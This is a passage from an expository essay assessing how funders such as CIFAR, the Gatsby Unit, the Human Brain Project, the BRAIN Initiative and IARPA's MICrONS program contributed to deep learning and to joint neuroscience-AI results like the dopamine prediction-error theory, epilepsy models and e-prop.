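Here w_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, ε is a small step size, and the angle brackets give how often the two units are on together. If a pair is on together more often with real digits than with reconstructed ones, the weight goes up. The network misclassified 1.25% of a standard test set of 10,000 digits, compared with 1.4% for support vector machines, the favored method at the time.

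By the end of 2006, Bengio's group in Montreal and LeCun's in New York had also trained deep networks layer by layer. This is the best evidence that CIFAR's meetings mattered, because three laboratories that met regularly took up the same unfashionable idea within months of each other. Hinton also lists two CIFAR workshops, in December 2005 and April 2006, on "energy-based" learning, the family that includes Boltzmann machines. But he had developed the training rule in London and published it in 2002, before the program began. The Toronto paper could well have appeared without CIFAR, but the quick response in Montreal and New York is harder to explain without it, although the three researchers had known one another for years.

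In 2012, a contest result convinced many other researchers that neural networks worked. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had entered a network in a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had built at Princeton and Stanford. The network had about 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

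The network did not use the 2006 method. Its units passed positive totals on unchanged and output zero otherwise, so the slope for an active unit was 1 and the correction no longer shrank at each layer. The philosopher Peter Ludlow argues in 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* that Boltzmann machines have little to do with today's AI. A University of Toronto article on Hinton's Nobel lecture calls the restricted version pivotal in training deep networks. Ludlow is right about the technology, since developers dropped this kind of pretraining within a few years. But it gave people a reason to try deep networks again, and it directly influenced speech recognition. Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl applied pretrained networks to speech from 2009, and Microsoft, Google and IBM soon worked with them.

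### Rival explanations of deep learning's rise

Slow training had held neural networks back for decades, according to The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think*. Graphics processors sped up training because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once, and Nvidia made them much easier to program in 2007.

A laboratory outside the program showed how much difference faster hardware and more training data made. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, trained a deep network on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation and no pretraining. They used a graphics card and enlarged the training set with slightly distorted copies of the digits. The network's error rate was 0.35%, less than a third of the 2006 figure. In 2011 the same group's networks made fewer mistakes than people did at recognizing German traffic signs. IDSIA's Jürgen Schmidhuber had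 published a form of layer-by-layer pretraining in the early 1990s.

Labeled data mattered as much. The contest supplied 1.2 million labeled photographs, and a network with 60 million weights would have memorized a much smaller set. The table below traces the main components of the 2012 network.

| Ingredient | Where it came from | Connection to CIFAR's program |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Several inventors, 1970–1986 | None |
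| Convolutional layers, which look for the same small pattern all over an image | Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan (1980), LeCun at Bell Labs (1989) | LeCun joined later |
| Units that do not shrink the correction | Older idea, which Hinton's and LeCun's groups revived in 2009–2010 | Members' work during the program |
| Graphics processors | Nvidia; early use at Stanford and IDSIA | Andrew Ng of Stanford was a member; CIFAR workshop in 2011 |
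| 1.2 million labeled photographs | Li's team and online workers | None |

CIFAR-10, a dataset named after CIFAR, is smaller than ImageNet and has 60,000 tiny labeled pictures. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Hinton assembled it, and it became a standard test after its release in 2009. Krizhevsky practiced on it before working on ImageNet.

IDSIA had nearly everything the 2012 network needed except the large dataset, so somebody would probably have won the contest with a deep network within a few years anyway. CIFAR's half a million dollars a year plausibly made this happen sooner and helped determine where. The location mattered for Canada, where the federal government put $125 million into a national AI strategy in 2017. CIFAR runs the strategy with institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto.

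### Whether the brain scientists shaped the results

The program brought in people who studied brains. At the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Bruno Olshausen taught biological vision and Hugh Wilson taught binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates between two images shown to different eyes. About half of the 17 CIFAR workshops that Hinton lists between July 2004 and April 2012 had titles about perception or the brain, including "Cortical learning mechanisms" and "Inhibitory Interneurons".

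Neuroscience and psychology contributed much less to the famous results. The algorithm in the 2006 papers doesn't depend on either field, since Boltzmann machines come from statistical physics. Biology did contribute to the 2012 network, but through work done decades earlier. Fukushima based the layered design on recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made around 1960 from the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to an edge at one spot and others respond to the same edge anywhere nearby. CIFAR's program had no part in that cross-disciplinary result.

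The University of Toronto describes the program as focused on machine learning and computer vision, which fits the results better than the proposal does. *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019) quotes a 2014 interview in which Hinton called the program "crucial" because it put the best people in contact with one another. He did not mention their disciplines. So the program mainly supported a kind of computer science that most computer scientists had given up on.

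Mixing disciplines may have mattered most at the funder. In 2004, a panel of AI specialists would probably have rejected the proposal, because most of them thought neural networks were a dead end. Silverman was a physician and had no stake in that consensus. Because the institute invited proposals from every field, it could also judge this one as a project on the brain. A funder could protect unfashionable work within a single discipline in the same way, by having outsiders review it.

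Neuroscience has a larger place in the program now. CIFAR says the program aims to use neuroscience for machine learning and to use machine learning to understand brains. One of the program's two current directors, Konrad Kording, is a neuroscientist.

### The government's evaluation

ISED's 2022 report covers all of CIFAR from 2016 to 2021, a period well after the work that made CIFAR famous. ISED surveyed past and current participants (219 replied, or 30%), held 31 interviews and wrote five case studies, including one on Learning in Machines & Brains. The only interviews for the case studies were with managers of the three national AI institutes.

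Of 160 program members who answered the question, 38 (24%) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR. Another 63% said it might have happened, but its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. These are the most direct estimates available of what difference CIFAR made, but they come from people who benefit from its funding. ISED acknowledges this bias and the difficulty of separating CIFAR's effect from that of other funders.

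CIFAR members reported 11,741 major publications over five years, but ISED treated the figure with caution because some individual reports were implausibly high and co-authors had reported the same papers. A search of a commercial database found 1,802 publications by 370 CIFAR authors between 2015 and 2020. The two counts do not cover quite the same things, but ISED recommended better checks on the data. The database papers averaged 27.8 citations, compared with 11.2 for Canadian research as a whole, and 27% were among the world's 10% most cited. Much of that gap probably exists because CIFAR chooses researchers who are already eminent. ISED still judged CIFAR's model efficient, and its interviewees suggested no alternative.

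### The Gatsby Unit

Hinton became the founding director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London in 1998. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, set up by David Sainsbury of the British supermarket family, funds the unit. Hinton lists £10 million in funding for 1998 to 2008, or £1 million a year, several times what CIFAR's program received.

CIFAR paid scattered researchers to meet, while Gatsby paid a few faculty, along with their students and postdocs, to work in one building. The staff did little undergraduate teaching and did not depend on a series of short grants. The first faculty included Zoubin Ghahramani, who worked on machine learning, Zhaoping Li, a physicist who studied vision, and Peter Dayan, who directed the unit from 2002 to 2017. Students took courses in both neuroscience and machine learning, whatever their first degree was in.

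Hinton returned to Toronto after three years, while Dayan stayed. Dayan had already helped produce one of the clearest joint results in the study of minds and machines.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's group at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A light came on shortly before the monkey got a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned what the light meant, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, they went quiet at the moment it was due.

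That last reaction was the puzzling one, because nothing had happened at that moment. An explanation already existed in computer science. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, had started from a finding in animal psychology, that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and had turned it into a learning algorithm. At each moment it computes a prediction error:

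$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the total reward the learner expected from the current moment on, and V(next) is the total it expects from the next moment on. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive if things turn out better than expected and negative if they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

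Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. The value before the light stays at 0 because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so it expects nothing in the next few seconds. The value after the juice is also 0 because no more is coming. Only V(wait), the value of waiting between light and juice, changes with experience. When the light comes on, δ = 0 + V(wait) − 0. When the juice is due, δ = r + 0 − V(wait).

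| | V(wait) | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The three rows match the three recordings: a burst at the juice, a burst at the light, and a burst at the light followed by a pause. The formula also predicts δ partway through learning. If the learner corrects half of each error, V(wait) is 0.5 after one trial, so on the second trial δ is 0.5 at both the light and the juice.

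In the mid-1990s, Read Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski worked out the theory, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared it with the recordings in *Science*. The algorithm explained the odd reactions in the recordings, and the recordings linked the algorithm to the brain, a connection that had not been known before. The idea that learning depends on surprise had come from psychology.

The match isn't exact. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing rate has much less room to fall when a reward is worse than expected than to rise when it is better. But the theory has passed a demanding test. Rats normally learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food, because the food doesn't surprise them. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons when the food arrived, and the rats did learn about the new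 signal. Some neuroscientists still dispute the theory. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice fits better with a process that works backward from a reward to its likely cause.

No institute like CIFAR or the Gatsby Unit paid for the discovery. The US Air Force funded much of Sutton and Barto's early work. The 1997 paper credits the US National Institute of Mental Health for supporting the theory, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, several medical charities and the McDonnell-Pew program for supporting the monkey experiments. The McDonnell-Pew program aimed to connect psychology with neuroscience, so cross-disciplinary money had a small share. The Gatsby Unit opened a year after the paper came out and hired someone who had already done this kind of work, so counting the discovery among the unit's achievements would be a selection effect.

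### What the Gatsby Unit added

Gatsby money did help pay for later work on the same question. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation for why a rat that has pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food, while a rat with less training stops. In their account, the brain has two ways of choosing. One stores a value for each action and updates it with prediction errors. It allows quick choices but is slow to adjust when the food loses its appeal. The other works out the consequences of each action afresh. The brain relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time, and long training favors the stored values. The explanation needed both psychologists' experiments on rats and mathematics from computer science.

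The unit's best-known alumni, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met there and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014. Hassabis had come to the unit as a postdoc after a neuroscience doctorate elsewhere in University College London, and Legg had come after a doctorate at IDSIA. DeepMind's first famous result, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, combined a deep network with a learning rule based on Sutton and Barto's prediction error. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work, had been Hinton's student in Toronto.

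Gatsby's role was similar to Sloan's at San Diego, since it provided a place where two people with an unusual combination of interests were likely to meet. Hassabis had already run a video game company and gone into neuroscience partly to get ideas for AI, so a similar company might well have existed without the unit. Private investors paid for the research that followed.

DeepMind later contributed an idea to neuroscience in turn. Its researchers had found that programs learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards, not just the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind, with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, reported the same pattern in mice, where some dopamine neurons behaved as if they expected large rewards and others as if they expected small ones.

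### The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

In 2013 the US National Science Foundation gave MIT $25 million over five years for a Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, and later renewed the funding for another five. Tomaso Poggio, a physicist by training who had spent decades studying vision, directed it, with Harvard as the main partner. Its aim, to understand intelligence in brains and build it in machines, was similar to that of Hinton's CIFAR program, but its budget of $5 million a year was about ten times as large. Unlike CIFAR, it paid directly for research staff. It also ran a summer school at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

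One of the best-known papers the center supported is a study of handwritten characters by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, which *Science* published in 2015. People can see one example of an unfamiliar letter and recognize others, while the neural networks of the time needed many examples. The three collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people online. They wrote a program that treats a character as a sequence of pen strokes and learns from some alphabets how strokes usually combine. Given one example of a new character and asked to find its match among 20 others, people were wrong 4.5% of the time, the program 3.3% and a standard deep network 13.5%. When judges tried to tell the program's drawings from people's, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

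This work meets the test for a joint result. The idea that people understand a letter through how someone would draw it came from cognitive psychology, the learning method came from machine learning, and experiments on people showed how closely the method matched them. The work had less effect on AI than the CIFAR group's. Developers made later systems good at learning from a few examples mainly by training much larger networks on much more data, and they took little from the stroke-by-stroke approach.

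The center also contributed less to the paper than the date suggests. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had published an early version with Jason Gross in 2011, two years before the center opened. Salakhutdinov had been Hinton's student and an early member of the CIFAR program.

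## Large brain projects and what AI gained from them

The MIT center opened in 2013 with $5 million a year. That same year, the European Union and the United States each started a brain project that would cost more than ten times as much. The European Union promised that its project would lead to new kinds of computers and better medicine. A US intelligence agency soon added a third project, mainly to improve machine learning. All three contributed a great deal to neuroscience and much less to AI.

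### The Human Brain Project's first plan

The Human Brain Project grew out of detailed simulations of small pieces of rat cortex, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram had been running at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne since 2005. The applicants proposed to build computing infrastructure that neuroscientists everywhere could share, and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram went further and said the project could simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within ten years. The EU chose it as one of its first two "flagships", long programs intended to strengthen European industry, and promised it €1 billion.

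The Human Brain Project received €607 million in total, which paid for more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the EU's share at €406 million, but the official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), counts the whole sum as EU funding.

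Many neuroscientists thought the aim was out of reach. Markram's group published its most detailed simulation in 2015, and it covered about 31,000 neurons from a young rat, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Missing knowledge was arguably a bigger problem than size. Nobody had a wiring diagram of the human brain or a theory of which details mattered, so a simulation could run perfectly and still explain nothing about how people see, remember or decide. Cognitive neuroscientists, who study those abilities, could at least have specified what the simulation should be able to do.

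In 2014 the three-person committee that ran the project, which included Markram, cut a large part of the cognitive research, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and eventually several hundred, signed an open letter to the European Commission that criticized the project's management and scientific direction and asked for independent oversight. Markram says the argument was over money and that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite under a single vision.

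Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that it might never have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious" goal. If O'Leary is right, the goal that later divided the project also helped it win funding.

### The redesign

The board brought in a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In March 2015 the mediators recommended that the project set fewer, concrete goals it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, and award part of the budget through open competitions so that outside teams could join. The board had already voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger one.

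The change most relevant to other funders was the "co-design project", in which scientists and engineers had to work out together what a tool should do, in enough detail for the engineers to build it. Previously, separate groups had studied cognition, built software and designed robots, each hoping the others would use its results. The co-design rule was meant to turn this multidisciplinary work into interdisciplinary work by making collaboration a contractual requirement.

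It worked in part. In one co-design project, researchers on vision and movement supplied findings that modelers built into simulations. Pipa and colleagues judged this approach much more successful than what came before. But the six computing platforms that the project launched in 2016 were at first "rather independent", according to its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, and joining them took most of the remaining years. Near the end, Viktor Jirsa, a board member, said that the robotics work still had no link to the clinical work. Some of this probably came from the usual difficulties of large teams spread across many distant institutions, which other researchers have measured, but the project had also spent its first years building the parts separately.

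### What the Commission's experts found

Pipa and four other outside scientists finished their evaluation in July 2024. Their summary is glowing, but the chapters behind it are more mixed. EBRAINS, the successor organization, presented the conclusion as "strongly positive" in its *Independent expert report* and mentioned no criticism.

The panel gave its strongest praise to an atlas of the human brain, an online platform called EBRAINS, and a set of computer models of individual epilepsy patients. The project's researchers drew the atlas's more than 200 maps of separate areas from thin slices of several donated brains, so that users can see how much each area varies between people. EBRAINS has about 160 tools for storing, analyzing and simulating brain data, and it had about 8,500 users by September 2023.

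The panel judged the work on cognition and AI much less favorably. The early cognitive studies produced almost 150 articles but rarely went beyond the state of the art, which Pipa and colleagues blame mainly on a failure to use the project's own infrastructure. Even late in the project, it was funding good but unconnected studies on subjects such as personality traits and the sense of smell. AI was not in the original proposal. When the project added it, researchers from different fields found it harder to work together than in other areas and split into small groups running parallel studies. The panel called the result fragmented and saw little direct impact on the applications anticipated in the proposal.

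Much of what the panel praised also existed before the project began in October 2013:

| Output | Before the project | What the project added |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain atlas | Detailed 3D reconstruction of one brain, published in June 2013 | Maps from more brains, data on nerve fibers, links to simulation tools |
| The Virtual Brain, a whole-brain simulator | Working software by 2013 | Models of individual patients, now in a clinical trial |
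| NEST, a simulator for networks of neurons | Published by 2007 | Connections to The Virtual Brain and to robots |
| SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two brain-inspired computers | Both under way in earlier projects | Software, public access and second-generation chips |
| EBRAINS | Nothing comparable | All of it |

The project was therefore better at connecting and maintaining existing tools than at discovering things. This work is useful and ordinary grants seldom pay for it, but it is far from emulating the brain. Some former insiders had expected more. Fred Wolf, a physicist at Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, said that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough.

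The assessment is weak evidence, at the bottom of the Maryland scale. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show what €607 million in ordinary neuroscience grants would have produced. The Commission funded the project and commissioned the evaluation, and its director general for digital policy wrote an enthusiastic foreword. The panel also cites the Commission's further €38 million for EBRAINS as a sign of success, but the Commission had rejected a first application for that money in March 2023 and reopened the competition three months later. The new grant began half a year before the panel finished its report. The panel's criticisms are easier to trust than its praise, since it had no obvious reason to invent them.

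EBRAINS still depends on this kind of money. The €38 million grant ends on December 31, 2026, and has contributed to over a hundred publications and more than 120 new datasets, according to EBRAINS. A further €1.4 million, from June 2026 to November 2027, pays for EBRAINS to set up a permanent legal body with a financial plan. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 2029–2036 as the period of regular operation. To cover the gap, the EU offered €32 million for the next round of services, with applications due in June 2026, according to reflecta's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*.

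### The epilepsy models

About 30% of people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs, and for many of them the best hope is surgery to remove the tissue where seizures start. No scan shows that tissue directly. About 40% of patients who have the surgery still have seizures afterward, a rate that has barely improved in 50 years, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*.

Jirsa's group in Marseille builds a model of each patient's brain. It divides the brain into regions and estimates from scans how strongly each pair is connected. In a simple version of the model, two equations describe each region:

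$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = 4.1 - x_i^3 - 2x_i^2 - z_i$$

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(4(x_i - \eta_i) - z_i - K\sum_j w_{ij}(x_j - x_i)\Big)$$

Here x is the region's electrical activity, and z is a quantity that ends a seizure. The number η is the region's excitability, w is the strength of its connection to another region, K scales all the connections, and τ is large, which makes z change slowly.

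The equations give a threshold for seizures. A region on its own can rest only if its activity settles below x = −4/3, because above that point small disturbances grow. At that point, the first equation gives z = 4.1 + 2.37 − 3.56 = 2.91, and the second gives η = x − z/4 = −1.33 − 0.73 = −2.06. A region with excitability η above −2.06 has seizures by itself, and one below −2.06 stays quiet unless a neighbor disturbs it. If a neighbor is having a seizure, the difference in activity is 2, and K times w is 0.2, then the last term subtracts 0.4 from the bracket, which has the same effect as raising η by 0.1. A region at −2.10 would then behave as if it were at −2.00 and could join the seizure.

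The software looks for the excitability values that best reproduce seizures recorded through electrodes in the patient's brain. Regions with values above the threshold are candidates for removal, and the team can disconnect them in the model to see whether the simulated seizures stop.

*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a retrospective test of the model on 53 patients. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions the model flagged (a precision of 0.6). Twenty-five of the patients had had surgery. Among those whose seizures stopped, about 3% of the flagged regions lay outside the tissue surgeons had removed, compared with about 41% among those whose seizures continued. This pattern would make sense if surgeons had left seizure-causing tissue behind in the second group, though a model can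 look good in hindsight for other reasons.

The EPINOV trial, which started in 2019, tests the model properly. Veeva's trial listing, *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software*, describes a design in which 356 patients are randomly assigned to two groups and surgical teams see the model's results for only one group. The teams know which group each patient is in, so the model could also influence other parts of how they assess or treat patients.

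In late 2025 Jirsa presented first insights, and a colleague described two patients. For one of them, the model's results suggested that a smaller operation would have been enough. The evaluation phase was due to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. Even with a good result, the software would not reach hospitals immediately, because the company developing it must validate the commercial version separately. Zhao and colleagues still describe such models as largely investigational.

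If the trial succeeds, this will be the Human Brain Project's clearest joint result. It needed the mathematics of dynamical systems, brain imaging and neurosurgeons' recordings. Jirsa told Scientific American that the trial would not have been possible outside EBRAINS, but he is now EBRAINS's chief science officer. The trial also belongs to a French project with funding from France's national research agency, so the Human Brain Project deserves only part of the credit.

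### Neuromorphic computing

Neuromorphic computers have parts that work somewhat like neurons. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses much of its energy moving numbers between them. A neuromorphic chip stores the strength of each connection close to the unit that uses it, and its units stay inactive until there is a signal to send.

The simplest version of such a unit keeps a running total of its inputs that leaks over time. Suppose the total loses 10% at each step, an input of 0.5 arrives at every step, and the unit sends a signal, called a spike, when the total reaches 1. The total goes from 0.5 to 0.95 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5) and then to 1.355, so the unit spikes at the third step and resets to zero.

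Spiking chips save computation because most units are silent at any given moment. If a network has 1,000 units with 1,000 connections each, and every unit fires about once a second, as many neurons in the cortex do, then on average one unit fires per millisecond. The chip has to update only that unit's 1,000 connections, while a conventional network of the same size would process all million at every step. But a spike is all or nothing, like the sudden step in Rosenblatt's early networks, which makes ordinary backpropagation hard to apply.

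SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, uses many simple digital processors of the kind found in mobile phones and runs at the same speed as a brain. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg, uses analog circuits whose voltages imitate those of neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than a brain, so it can simulate a day of learning in under nine seconds. Earlier British and EU grants funded the development of both. The Human Brain Project paid for the software that let outsiders use them, opened both to the public and supported their successors, SpiNNaker2 and BrainScaleS-2. Pipa and colleagues also credit it with PyNN, a programming language that works on both machines, but the paper they cite for PyNN is from 2009, before the project began.

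The project's laboratories competed to simulate a small patch of cortex in real time on different hardware. SpiNNaker did so first, with fairly old chips, and teams using graphics processors and supercomputers later matched it on newer ones. The project was unusually well placed to run this comparison because it included all the competing machines.

Its best contribution to AI was probably e-prop, a learning rule that Wolfgang Maass's group at Graz published in 2020. To train a network on a sequence, such as speech, standard backpropagation stores everything the network did and then works backward through it. Brains can't do that. With e-prop, each connection keeps a fading record of its own recent activity, and the network broadcasts a signal about current errors:

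$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\varepsilon \sum_t L_j(t)\, e_{ij}(t)$$

Here e is the record for the connection from unit i to unit j, L is the error signal that reaches unit j at time t, and ε is a small step size. A connection changes most if it was active shortly before its receiving unit got a large error signal, and the network never needs to replay its past activity. In tests on speech and video games, e-prop performed nearly as well as the standard method. Neuroscientists had found such fading records in real synapses, and computer scientists supplied the theory of gradients, so e-prop meets the test for a joint result.

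Commercial use of neuromorphic machines is at an early stage. SpiNNcloud, a spin-off from Dresden, sells SpiNNaker2 machines, and Sandia National Laboratories in the US began running one in 2025. Intel built a larger neuromorphic machine in 2024. The companies behind the leading AI models still train them on graphics processors and similar chips. These chips suit dense multiplication, and the companies already have the software for them.

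### The US BRAIN Initiative

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. In 2014 its planners, led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome, asked for $4.5 billion over ten years, mainly to develop better ways of recording from, mapping and controlling brain cells. They did not promise to simulate anything. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for most of the initiative, sought out teams that combined biologists with engineers, physicists and statisticians. It spread the money over many separate grants, so if one group failed or left, the others carried on. John Ngai, who directs the initiative, told Scientific American that big science doesn't always need a moonshot when the steps toward the goal are uncertain.

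The tools arrived roughly on schedule. One of them, dLight, is a protein that glows when dopamine reaches a cell, so researchers can watch dopamine levels change in a living animal. The initiative's largest joint effort was a census of cell types. In October 2023 its researchers published 21 papers that together described more than 3,000 types of cell in the human brain. Two months later they published an atlas of the whole mouse brain. A group at the Allen Institute in Seattle had measured which genes were active in about 4 million cells and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters.

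There are also medical results. In a 2023 study funded by the BRAIN Initiative, a team treated ten patients with severe depression using implanted electrodes and reported a brain signal that tracked recovery. Nine of the patients improved substantially. Pipa and colleagues mention the study as an example of work that the European project's atlas might one day support.

NIH's BRAIN budget rose from $46 million in 2014 to $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The drop came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set aside $1.5 billion for the initiative in amounts that varied by year, including $450 million in 2023, $172 million in 2024 and $91 million in 2025. Congress did not raise the regular budget to fill the gap. The law's last payment came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Separate grants had protected the initiative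 from the quarrels that nearly broke up its European counterpart, but they did not protect it from the drop in funding.

None of these results changed how developers build AI, and the planners had not said they would. The planners of one part of US brain research did promise such a change.

### MICrONS

In the mid-2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US spy agencies, launched Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a program that cost about $100 million. Its managers reasoned that a small piece of cortex learns from far fewer examples than a machine does, so seeing its wiring and activity together might let researchers work out its algorithm and copy it.

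Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine showed video clips to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of its visual cortex. A team at the Allen Institute then cut that tissue, about 1/500 of the brain, into some 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. A group at Princeton used neural networks to trace each cell's branches from slice to slice. The main results came out in *Nature* and a sister journal in April 2025. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells, about 4 kilometers of wiring and 523 million synapses, the points where neurons connect, and takes up 1.6 petabytes. People have checked the tracing for only a small share of the cells.

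The most relevant paper for machine learning compared the wiring with the recordings. Neurons that responded to similar features of a video were more likely to connect than other neurons whose branches came equally close, and this held across layers and areas of the cortex. The researchers also trained an ordinary artificial neural network on a simple image task, and it developed the same pattern on its own. Removing connections between similar units hurt its performance more than removing random connections.

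That is a real discovery about the cortex, but it weakens IARPA's reasoning, at least on this point, because the network had already learned the rule through training and the mouse wasn't needed to discover it. Another paper showed that inhibitory cells, which quiet other neurons, connect to other neurons much more selectively than many people had assumed. Machine learning again helped neuroscience in a third paper, which used a network trained on recordings from several mice to predict how a new mouse's neurons would respond to unfamiliar kinds of video.

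The closest these projects came to giving AI an algorithm was a 2019 study by members of the Baylor group. They recorded how mouse neurons responded to thousands of images and worked out which images the mouse's visual cortex represented as similar. They then trained a network to recognize the objects in CIFAR-10, penalizing it when the similarities between its representations of images differed from the mouse's. The resulting network coped better with noisy images and with some deliberate attempts to fool it. Developers have not widely adopted the method, which needs recordings of neural activity rather than a wiring diagram.

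The project took ten years and $100 million, and produced an outstanding dataset but no algorithm in general use. It may be too soon to judge, since the main papers are less than two years old and researchers will use the data for a long time. But the project's premise dates from a time when machine vision was the central problem in AI and brains were clearly better at it than machines, and AI has since advanced without the wiring data.

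### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Supporters call research that combines neuroscience and AI "NeuroAI". In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), 27 researchers, including Zador, Escola, Bengio, LeCun and Sejnowski, argue that neuroscience has long driven progress in AI and would do so again with more money. They cite convolutional networks, which go back to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings in cats, and reinforcement learning, which includes Sutton and Barto's prediction errors. Hassabis (2017) made a similar case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, calling the brain the only existing proof that human-level intelligence is possible.

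Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, checked the original papers. Hubel and Wiesel found that the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, the patches of the scene to which they respond, vary a good deal in shape and in size, from 4 to 10 degrees across. In a convolutional network, all the units in a set are identical copies applied to different parts of the image. This contradicts the biology, but it made the networks practical by reducing the number of weights to learn. If 10,000 units each cover a 5 × 5 patch of an image, the network has 250,000 weights to learn when each unit has its own, but only 25 when the units share them.

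Gershman makes a similar point about reinforcement learning by comparing two of Sutton and Barto's publications on animal learning, from 1981 and 1990. The experimental evidence was largely the same in both, but only the later one had the prediction-error algorithm. If the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it would have appeared in 1981. It appeared in 1990 because Sutton and Barto had worked out the engineering problem in the meantime. The dopamine findings came after both publications.

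This argument is convincing on the details but a little too strict about inspiration. Hubel and Wiesel's work gave Fukushima the overall plan of his network, even though he simplified the biology, and the animal-learning experiments gave Sutton and Barto the problem to solve. But Gershman is right that neither algorithm could have been derived from the data alone. Researchers need a theory to know what to look for, and in his examples the theory usually came from mathematics or engineering. This is one possible reason a complete wiring diagram has not produced an algorithm.

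Other borrowings seem weaker. DeepMind's Atari program stored its past experiences and learned from random samples of them, and its designers compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent events during rest and sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had already introduced the technique in 1992 to make learning more efficient. Zador and colleagues also cite attention, which lets a language model weigh the other words in a text when it processes one of them, but they describe its link to the brain as loose. They concede that exchange between the fields is now far less common and often rests on findings that are decades old. The findings they credit most came from small laboratories, long before brain research received billions in funding.

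Most of the 27 are brain researchers who were asking for money, so they had an interest in the outcome of this debate. The MIT center that supported Gershman's paper existed to connect the two fields, so his conclusion went against his funder's premise. He still sees neuroscience as a useful check on AI. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find something like it in the brain, that is a fairly good clue that the algorithm is on the right track.

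Much of the exchange of ideas between the two fields now runs from AI to neuroscience. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) proposes that neuroscientists test whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (Arbib, 2025) reviews a workshop that the BRAIN Initiative held in 2024. Arbib welcomes the conversation but warns that fitting artificial networks to ever larger brain datasets can distract researchers from finding out how the brain works.

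The case for future NeuroAI research depends on what AI still can't do. In 2022 Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real one does. They argued that a four-year-old, or even a simple animal, was far ahead of any machine at moving through the world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, lists three gaps: AI can't interact with the physical world, its learning is brittle, and it wastes energy and data.

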